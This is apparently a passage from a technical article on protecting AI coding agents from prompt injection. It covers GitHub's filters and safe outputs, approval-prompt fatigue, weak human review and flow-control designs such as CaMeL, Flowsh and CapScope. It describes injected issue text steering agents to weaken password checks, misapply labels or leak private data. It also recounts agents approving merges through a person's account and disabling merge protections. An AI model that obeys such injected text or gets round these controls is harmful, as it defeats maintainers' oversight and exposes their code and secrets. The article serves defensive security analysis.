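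Withholding outsiders' comments also hides useful details from Copilot, because people who report a bug often add the error log or the steps to reproduce it in a later comment. The maintainer will probably paste the missing details into a comment of their own, and the agent will then read the outsider's text as part of a trusted user's comment.

### Filtering hidden text

GitHub removes hidden characters and markup comments from issues and comments before Copilot receives them. A maintainer who reads an issue before assigning it therefore sees roughly what Copilot will see, though the remaining text may still be unsafe. In the Comment and Control attack of April 2026, hidden text in an assigned issue did reach Copilot. GitHub doesn't say when it added the filter, so Guan may have tested the agent before the filter existed or found a way past it.

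Nakibly and Babo's replay supports this kind of filter, since every attack failed once they removed the comments in the markup. But they advise against removing all hidden text, because most of it comes from projects instructing their own agents. In the database project ClickHouse, for example, a maintainer used a hidden comment to tell the project's AI reviewer to include a certain word in its report. A blanket filter would remove that instruction before the reviewer received it.

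They overstate the damage slightly when they write that such a filter disables every project's own markers. By their count, ordinary software reads 533 of the 1,519 coordination markers, and these would still work if the filter cleaned only the model's input. The other 986, which a model reads, would stop working.

They propose filtering by author instead. The harness would look up who wrote each issue or comment, keep hidden text from the project's members and bots, and remove it from everyone else's posts. Text copied from the project's templates appears under outsiders' names, so the harness would also need to recognise it by comparing it with the template files in the repository. They suggest that projects treat any other hidden text as an anomaly worth looking at.

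This would have removed most of the attacks they found, since 30 of the 43 came from accounts other than the repository owner's. Of those 30 accounts, 29 had no association with the project and one has since been deleted. The other 13 attacks came from the owner's account, and 11 of these were the copied issues with instructions for visiting agents to star the account's repositories. In those 11 cases, the owner was the attacker and the victim was whoever sent an agent to help. An agent working on other people's projects should therefore trust the accounts its own user trusts, which may not include the repository owner's.

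Filtering by author can also fail in other ways:

- A trusted account can pass on an outsider's words. The Discord bot that turned players' suggestions into issues belonged to the project, so a filter that trusts the project's bots would have kept the hidden request for a million points.
- GitHub's labels for authors are ambiguous. An organisation's member whose membership is private appears as a "contributor", and so does an outsider who once had a small fix accepted. Contributors wrote 299 of the coordination markers. If the harness trusts them all, an attacker can earn trust by correcting a typo. If it trusts none, projects lose a fifth of their own markers.
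- An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, or steals a token that can post comments, writes with the maintainer's authority. The filter would then protect the attacker's text from removal.

Visible text passes through either filter. For a project that doesn't use hidden markers, the blanket filter seems better because it has almost no downside and doesn't depend on knowing whom to trust. Projects that do use markers have a reason to accept the extra complexity of the other filter, though Nakibly and Babo advise them not to let a hidden comment grant permission for anything. A label or check result that only maintainers can set is harder to forge.

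### What a finished change has to pass

If Copilot follows the stranger's instruction and weakens the password check while adding the dark theme, the change still has to get past several GitHub safeguards before it reaches the main version of the program.

Copilot can push to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of the pull request where someone mentioned it. It can't run the push command itself. Before Copilot finishes, GitHub checks the new code with CodeQL, a tool that looks for known kinds of security flaw, compares new dependencies with a database of vulnerable and malicious packages, and scans for secrets. Copilot's code review feature also reviews the code, and the agent then tries to fix any problems these checks have found. GitHub has extended the three scans to Claude and Codex when they work directly in GitHub repositories (*Security validation for third-party coding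 agents*, 2026).

Copilot submits its work as a draft pull request, which it can't mark as ready, approve or merge. The person who requested the work can't approve it either, so in a repository that requires an approval, a second person has to review it. This restriction adds little protection for a project that has one maintainer and doesn't require approvals.

The repository's automated workflows also don't run until someone with write access approves them. Workflows can hold secrets, and the agent may have changed the workflow files. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to skip this approval to get test results sooner (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Administrators can also turn off the scans.

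Copilot signs its commits, names the person who started the task as co-author, and links each commit to the session log. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) presents the signature as proof that the agent made the commit and nobody has tampered with it. A commit Copilot makes while following injected instructions gets the same "Verified" badge, because Copilot still made it.

| Control | What it can catch | What gets past it |
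|---|---|---|
| Pushes to one branch | Direct changes to the main version or to other people's branches | Harmful code on the permitted branch |
| Draft pull request and a separate approver | Harmful code, if the reviewer notices it | Secrets that left during the session |
| Approval before workflows run | Unreviewed code that would steal a workflow's secrets or misuse its token | Harmful code, if the person approves without reading it |
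| Code and dependency scanning | Familiar flaws and known bad packages | A flaw that depends on what the program is meant to do |
| Secret scanning | A secret in its usual form in the proposed code | A disguised secret, as in Comment and Control |
| Signed commits | Someone posing as Copilot or altering its work | An injected change that Copilot made itself |
| Session logs | Evidence of any of the four harms, afterwards | They record the harm without preventing it |

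These controls mostly cover code, so an injection that changes an agent's verdict instead can bypass nearly all of them. If it makes a triage agent mark a security report as a duplicate, there is no pull request to review. In July 2026, GitHub announced a partial fix. Its Issues page shows the reason for each change an agent makes and lets people review the change before it applies. This should expose crude forgeries, but an agent misled by a false note may repeat the note as its reason.

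The scans are weaker than the list of tools suggests. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested CodeQL on 90 pieces of AI-generated code, each with a vulnerability proved using the logic solver Z3, and CodeQL found none of the vulnerabilities. The models that wrote the code did better, recognising 70 of 89 vulnerabilities when asked to review their own work. Having a model review the code therefore seems worthwhile, though the models still missed about a fifth of the vulnerabilities in this test, and an attacker may also plant text that misleads the reviewer.

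In an early test, Copilot's own code review often missed serious flaws such as SQL injection and commented mainly on style and spelling (Amro and Alalfi, 2025, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*). That test is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about the current product.

### The other vendors

OpenAI relies more on the user's choices. After a Codex cloud task, the user reviews the changed lines and decides whether to open a pull request. Mentioning Codex in a pull request comment starts a cloud task with the pull request as context, and Codex can push a fix to the branch if it has permission, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. In Slack, Codex gathers what it needs from the conversation. In both pull requests and Slack, the agent may receive text from people other than the one who called it, as Copilot does with an assigned issue.

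Anthropic logs all operations in cloud sessions for auditing, but relies on GitHub's branch rules for most limits on what those sessions can push. A session may therefore face strict limits in one repository and almost none in another. Google's Jules relied mainly on an earlier check, asking the user to approve its plan, but Rehberger bypassed this check in 2025.

### Do people read approval prompts?

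Copilot's reviewer sees the work after the session, too late to prevent the theft of a secret. An approval prompt asks the user to allow a single action before the agent takes it, so it could prevent the theft if the user reads the prompt.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in a study environment and approved the agent's actions as they went. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, without letting anything dangerous run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

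The testers may have been less careful than a maintainer would be, because they weren't protecting their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were not subtle. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it fits the suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

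Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which may not be careless, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they exercise judgement when they understand what they are being asked. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line, the least informative form.

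An approval prompt can be useless even to a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

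Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has two parts. One scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if a tool result looks like an injection. The other is a model that judges the agent's proposed actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. If a web page causes Claude to try to send a password to a stranger, the page's text doesn't reach the second model. That model judges the proposed action against the user's messages, which contain no such request.

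In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft. Anthropic concedes that someone who already checks every action carefully may be worse off with auto mode.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested injections directly, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attempts worked against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's similar Auto-review. The agents used a browser connection built for the test, without the safeguards of the vendors' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards. Without auto mode, injections against the Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on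 average, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models themselves.

Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project. Anthropic lets these through because people can review them later in the version history. Catching the weakened password check would still depend on whoever reviews the change.

### Do reviewers notice a harmful change?

Maintainers now review agents' work much more often than they did in 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over half to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human work. Projects that sometimes skipped review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of agents' bug fixes. This is a reasonable way to save time, but an attacker can use the pattern to target the kinds of changes least likely to be reviewed.

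A recorded review may not involve a person, though. In the repositories studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests had some review, but other agents were the only reviewers for 58% of those. About 30% of agents' pull requests therefore had a visible human review. The share that a person read may be higher, since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

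People who look at an AI's code often miss security flaws. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 people who coded with an AI assistant, two of whom caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw at once that the AI's code let any user edit anybody's profile. The other asked the AI whether it had any further security concerns. The remaining 12 didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had security flaws. The sample is small, and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing a finished pull request.

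*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) concludes that reviewers often let recurring weaknesses through in agents' security patches while rejecting other changes over minor issues. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Santos, 2026) analysed more than 33,000 agents' pull requests and found that maintainers took longer over the security-related ones and merged them less often. A pull request that doesn't look security-related, such as one titled "Add dark theme", wouldn't receive that extra caution.

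Lenient review may do less damage to ordinary quality than critics fear. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined whether AI-written changes led to more repairs at a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers opened a bug fix within a week slightly more often after an AI-written change, but they also opened more new features. After allowing for this busier pace, the researchers found a difference of 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The result is less relevant to injection, because an attacker wants a flaw that causes no visible trouble, so that nobody has a reason to fix it.

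### Approvals that no person gave

GitHub's rules assume that approvals come from people, which is becoming less reliable. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code review give one of the approvals a repository requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes this option as off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. GitHub does not specify in either announcement whether one Copilot product may approve the other's work. A project that wants a second person to check for injected code should leave the option off, at least for files such as login code and workflows.

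An agent can also approve changes through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead and runs many Claude Code sessions at once. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version that didn't come from a bot had such an approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which.

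GitHub bars Copilot cloud agent from approving pull requests under its own identity. Manji's agents had no accounts of their own, so GitHub treated their actions as those of a senior colleague who could approve and merge pull requests and change the repository's rules. During an earlier security repair, agents used that access to switch off the protection around individual merges. An injected instruction could in principle make agents in such a setup do the same, although Manji reports no attack.

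Manji then checked the approval rule independently of GitHub's enforcement. For each merged pull request, a script confirmed that someone other than the author had approved the exact final version, and that the required tests had started and passed on that version before the merge. This took about a thousand read-only requests for 786 pull requests, few enough to repeat regularly. The check found 24 merges without that evidence from late September onward, when the team began working under the rule. One cause was a merge script that had recorded failed tests as passing. The company's two code reviewers told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines.

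## Can reading untrusted text be separated from the power to act?

In most of the products described so far, the same model reads a stranger's issue and decides which commands to run. Vendors limit what those commands can reach, but within those limits a fooled model still does what the stranger wants. Some designs split these two jobs, so the part that reads untrusted text can't act on it directly, even when it follows an injected instruction.

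### An agent that can only make requests

GitHub has built a system of this kind for pipeline agents. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview on 11 June 2026, lets a maintainer describe an automation in ordinary language and converts the description into a standard Actions workflow. A typical use is sorting issues (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the engineers assumed that an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, and would abuse any legitimate channel it had.

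The agent runs with read-only permissions. To change something on GitHub, it submits a structured request, such as one to add the label `bug` to an issue. After the agent finishes, a separate job with write permission checks the request against limits set by the owner and carries it out. GitHub calls these checked requests *safe outputs*. The agent's container holds no keys, because separate containers add the keys for the model and for any MCP servers.

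Suppose the calendar project uses this system to sort its issues, and the owner permits four labels: `bug`, `feature`, `security` and `duplicate`. The project also has a `release-now` label, which starts the release workflow. A stranger opens an issue that asks for a dark theme and tells the agent to apply `release-now` and post any keys it can find.

1. GitHub cleans the issue's text, for example by removing control characters and links to sites the workflow doesn't trust. The injected text is plain English, so it gets through.
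2. The agent obeys it. It finds no keys to post, but it does request the label `release-now`.
3. A second model examines the request for leaked secrets, malicious code and other violations, and can stop the workflow. Suppose it notices nothing.
4. The job that writes to GitHub compares the label with the owner's list. `release-now` isn't on the list, so the job rejects the request.

Unlike the third step, the fourth doesn't depend on a model's judgement. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes other fixed limits. By default, the agent can make up to five labelling requests per run, only for the issue that started the run, and only with labels that already exist. An owner can also block whole groups of labels, such as those that trigger other workflows. Under these defaults, when hackerbot-claw tried to make Datadog's agent label every open issue, the agent could have mislabelled only one, even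 if the model had followed the instruction.

### What the checks let through

If the stranger asks for `duplicate` instead, the request passes every fixed check because `duplicate` is a permitted label. This matters little if strangers can only affect their own issues. But if the agent also reads comments, anyone could try to get somebody else's security report dismissed as a duplicate.

A wrong label is most dangerous when it determines what happens next, as in the attempted attack on Microsoft's Agent Framework. A list of permitted answers couldn't have prevented it, since the agent has to be able to give the same answer for legitimate issues.

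Free text is harder to check than labels. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (July 2026) reported an attack called GitLost, which Noma Security had found in GitHub Agentic Workflows. The vulnerable workflow could read an organisation's private repositories and post a comment on a public issue. Text planted in an issue led the agent to put private data in that comment. The owner had permitted the workflow to post comments, and software that looks for tokens may not recognise a paragraph from a private document. A workflow can read other repositories only if the owner gives it an access token for them, so projects that haven't granted one aren't exposed to this leak.

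Code can get through in the same way. If the owner permits pull requests, the agent can request one that weakens the password check. The second model may notice, but it is no more certain than the first to judge correctly. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says that, under the staged design, a compromised component can affect only its own stage and what it passes to the next. A coding agent passes on code, so that influence may be all an attacker needs. GitHub also offers an experimental setting that automatically merges pull requests once they satisfy the project's rules, and an owner who uses it gives up much of the protection the separation provided.

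### Choosing what the agent may read

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that GitHub has added to limit what enters the agent, alongside the safe outputs that limit what leaves it. The filter ranks each issue, comment and commit by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by text from the project's members, text from other contributors, and text from accounts with no history. The owner sets a minimum rank, and the agent never receives anything below it. The filter withholds the whole item, whereas Nakibly and Babo proposed removing only the hidden text of untrusted authors.

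An agent that tidies up code can work entirely from merged material, but an agent that sorts issues has to read what outsiders write. For sorting, GitHub Next suggests a middle setting that excludes content from accounts with no history. A new user's request for a dark theme would then wait until a maintainer approved it with a label or a thumbs-up, so the maintainer would do some of the sorting. The approval would also cover the whole issue, including any injected instruction at the bottom. GitHub has a stricter lockdown mode that hides from the agent everything written by people without write access to the repository, and owners can turn it off for workflows that need to process all users' input.

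The filter is an application of *information-flow control*, an older security method in which software attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, explain how labels combine. A result inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

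{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Trust combines in a similar way, so a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is. GitHub's system already records which data came from private repositories, but GitHub Next says the system doesn't yet prevent that data from leaking elsewhere. A rule that blocked such leaks could have stopped GitLost, because the public can't read the repositories the data came from.

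### CaMeL: making the plan before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses information-flow control to protect the agent's plan. It develops the *dual LLM* pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools.

Suppose a maintainer asks an assistant to summarise the newest bug report and email the summary to a colleague, Maria.

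1. The first model sees only the maintainer's request. It writes a short program to fetch the report, have it summarised and send the result to Maria.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the summary, it gives the report to the second model, which can only return text.
3. The interpreter stores the summary without showing it to the first model, and records where it came from.
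4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the content against a policy.

An instruction in the bug report could change the summary's style or make it false. It couldn't add a step or send the email to someone else, because the program was written before the second model read the report. The records matter if the maintainer asks for a reply to whoever filed the report, because the address then comes from untrusted text. The policy can stop the interpreter from sending private data to that address. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) rates this as stronger isolation than marking the untrusted parts of a prompt.

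The protection depends on the quality of the interpreter and its policies. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some of Python's flexible features make it hard to determine in advance where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

CaMeL's developers tested it on web and email tasks, not on coding, as Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) point out in *Authority Is Not a String*. The tests therefore don't show how well the design would work for a coding agent. Later designs are less strict, and a coding agent needs something closer to the one in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). That system lets a model keep using tools after reading untrusted text, provided the flow rules permit each action. The paper compares it with CaMeL on workplace chat tasks.

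### Six patterns and a coding agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) places CaMeL in a family of six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
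| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model handles each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools does the reading | Distort the values that model returns |
| Code, then execute | The plan is a program, as in CaMeL | Distort the values the program handles |
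| Context minimisation | The software deletes text once a step no longer needs it | Influence the step that reads it |

One of the paper's ten case studies is a software-engineering agent that reads online documentation, installs packages and pushes commits. The first of three versions asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, which is tedious and doesn't catch everything. An agent steered by an injected prompt could avoid downloading a malicious package itself and instead write code that needs it, so that the user installs it later. The second version reads only trusted sources, which makes it much less useful.

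In the third and safest version, a model without tools converts documentation into a strict description of the functions a library offers, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. The coding agent sees only this description. The conversion will probably remove any injected instruction, but it also removes the explanations and examples. While adding the dark theme, the agent might learn that a colour library has a function for comparing two colours, but not which results mean that text is readable.

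A bigger objection is that the format suits documentation better than issues. A library's functions fit a standard description, but an issue may be about anything a user has noticed or wants. A coding agent with a command line is also among the most general kinds of agent, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models. They recommend building agents for particular applications instead.

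### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply because it doesn't prescribe an architecture. It says that in one session an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

A person or some other reliable check has to supervise any agent that needs all three properties. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers changes such as deleting a branch or editing code.

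Meta's example of a coding agent gives up the first property. The agent works on a company's internal systems, and a filter limits it to text by trusted authors. People review cases where the filter has removed something useful. This is practical inside a company but not for an open-source maintainer whose users are strangers. An agent may also switch combinations during a session. For example, it could research a problem on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be one-way, since anything injected during the research stays in the context.

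The rule seems too permissive for an agent that lacks only the second property. Meta says an injection would then have no meaningful impact, but, as with the trifecta, an agent that holds no secrets can still return code with a weakened password check. The code of a program people install could itself count as a sensitive system. That is probably the better reading, but under it nearly every coding agent that works on strangers' issues has all three properties. The rule then amounts to requiring human review, and many reviewers miss security flaws. Meta also warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval is disruptive for agents that work in the background.

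### When an error message determines the fix

Planning before reading works for Maria's email because the maintainer's request already implies the steps. A coding agent often can't plan before it reads. Suppose the calendar program's tests fail and the maintainer asks the agent to fix them. The error might show that a file is missing, that a function received a date in the wrong format, or that a package is out of date, and each calls for a different change. A plan made in advance could be little more than "read the error and do what it requires", which would give control to anyone who can influence the error message. The plan was supposed to prevent that.

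Bouras and colleagues describe a test that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has been replaced and a source file needs updating. The attacker chose the new key and could use it to forge logins. The agent can't distinguish this notice from a real one by its wording, and editing source files is a normal part of its job.

The strongest argument against strict separation is that it prevents the agent from doing its main job, because debugging consists of acting on what the last command returned. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested GPT-6.2 Sol on the 89 command-line tasks of the benchmark Terminal-Bench. It completed 77.9% of its runs without restrictions and 2.2% in a strict sandbox with read-only files and network access only to package registries. Under a coarse form of flow control, which treated everything a command returned as untrusted and confidential,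 it completed 21.3%. Hardly anyone would leave a protection on if it made the agent fail that often.

### Tracking each command

To reduce this drawback, Kim and colleagues built Flowsh, a command line that observes what each command does instead of assuming the worst. While a command runs, Flowsh records every file it opens and every site it contacts, and combines their labels with the label of the agent's context. It holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command ends and applies them only if the policy allows it. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. The labels stay with the files, so those containing untrusted text are still marked in later sessions.

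Kim and colleagues compared five settings in which nobody was available to approve exceptions. They used Terminal-Bench and 17 tasks from daily work, such as managing email and sorting software issues, and based 19 attacks on those 17 tasks. They assumed that the attacker gained complete control of the model as soon as it received the planted text.

| Setting | Terminal-Bench runs completed | Daily-work runs completed | Attacks that worked |
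|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 77.9% | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 64.8% | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 2.2% | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Coarse flow control | 21.3% | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 61.8% | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh recovered most of what coarse flow control had lost on Terminal-Bench, but only about 40% on the daily-work tasks. The standard sandbox, which Kim and colleagues modelled on Claude Code's settings, completed more runs on both and stopped all but one kind of attack. The sandbox may be the better choice for an owner who can accept an occasional failure.

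The coding result is also less encouraging than it looks, because Kim and colleagues labelled the Terminal-Bench files as trusted and public. The daily-work tasks better indicate what happens when an agent has to combine untrusted text with private data. Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 such runs without approvals, and 21 with an ideal approver who rejected attacks and accepted everything else. On the coding tasks, Flowsh asked for approval 0.4 times per completed run, while an unrestricted command line would have had to ask 9.7 times for the same assurance. Fewer requests might reduce the fatigue that makes people approve carelessly, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions.

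Flowsh also does not prevent all four kinds of harm. Its policy protects certain settings files from commands that untrusted text may have influenced, but it lets those commands edit the project's ordinary files because a coding agent could do little otherwise. It would therefore allow the weakened password check. The zero in the table covers only the attacks that Kim and colleagues tried, which aimed to leak data or alter protected files.

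### Splitting the task

The reply to the argument about cost is that a task may need both reading and acting without needing one agent to do both. Bouras and colleagues tested this with CapScope, which divides a repair among several agents. A coordinator plans the work, a runner executes the tests, a patcher edits the code, and a verifier runs the tests again. Before any of them opens a file, a model proposes the permissions the job needs, based only on the user's request and the file names. Ordinary software then enforces those permissions as an upper limit and gives each agent only some of them. The runner reads the test output but can't edit the source, so it can't act on the notice about the signing key.

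The evaluation of CapScope compared it with three simpler arrangements, using instructions planted in five places, including READMEs, source comments and test output. All four were divided into the same agents and differed only in those agents' permissions.

| Permissions | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
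| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Under CapScope, the model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs. The separate permissions stopped nearly all of those attempts, and the agents made at least as many repairs as under the shared policy. The main drawback was that runs took longer, partly because agents kept retrying actions that CapScope had refused.

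This is good evidence that separation can work for coding, but only for small jobs. The test used five short Python projects, each with one bug, and one inexpensive model, Qwen3.5-flash. In two failed runs, the initial model hadn't predicted that the repair would require editing the source. Such mistakes may be more common in large projects, where it is harder to predict which files a repair will involve. The initial model also reads file names. Bouras and colleagues didn't test these as a route for attacks, although an attack on Windsurf succeeded with just an instruction in a file name.

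Splitting work between agents helps only if the agent that reads the planted text lacks the permission the attacker needs. Suppose one agent, the runner, tests the code and another, the patcher, edits it. The runner can't make edits, but it has to tell the patcher what went wrong. If it convincingly repeats a false notice from the planted text, the patcher may make the attacker's change with permissions it legitimately has. Limiting the runner's report to fields such as the failed test's name and the line number would make this harder, but it would also remove details the patcher may need.

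For some requests, a person can read the untrusted text in the agent's place. The maintainer of the calendar program could read the stranger's issue, write "add a dark theme" in their own words, and give the agent only that sentence. The agent would lose very little information and would never see the stranger's text. This doesn't work well for a complicated bug report, because the agent often needs the original error log and steps to reproduce the problem most.
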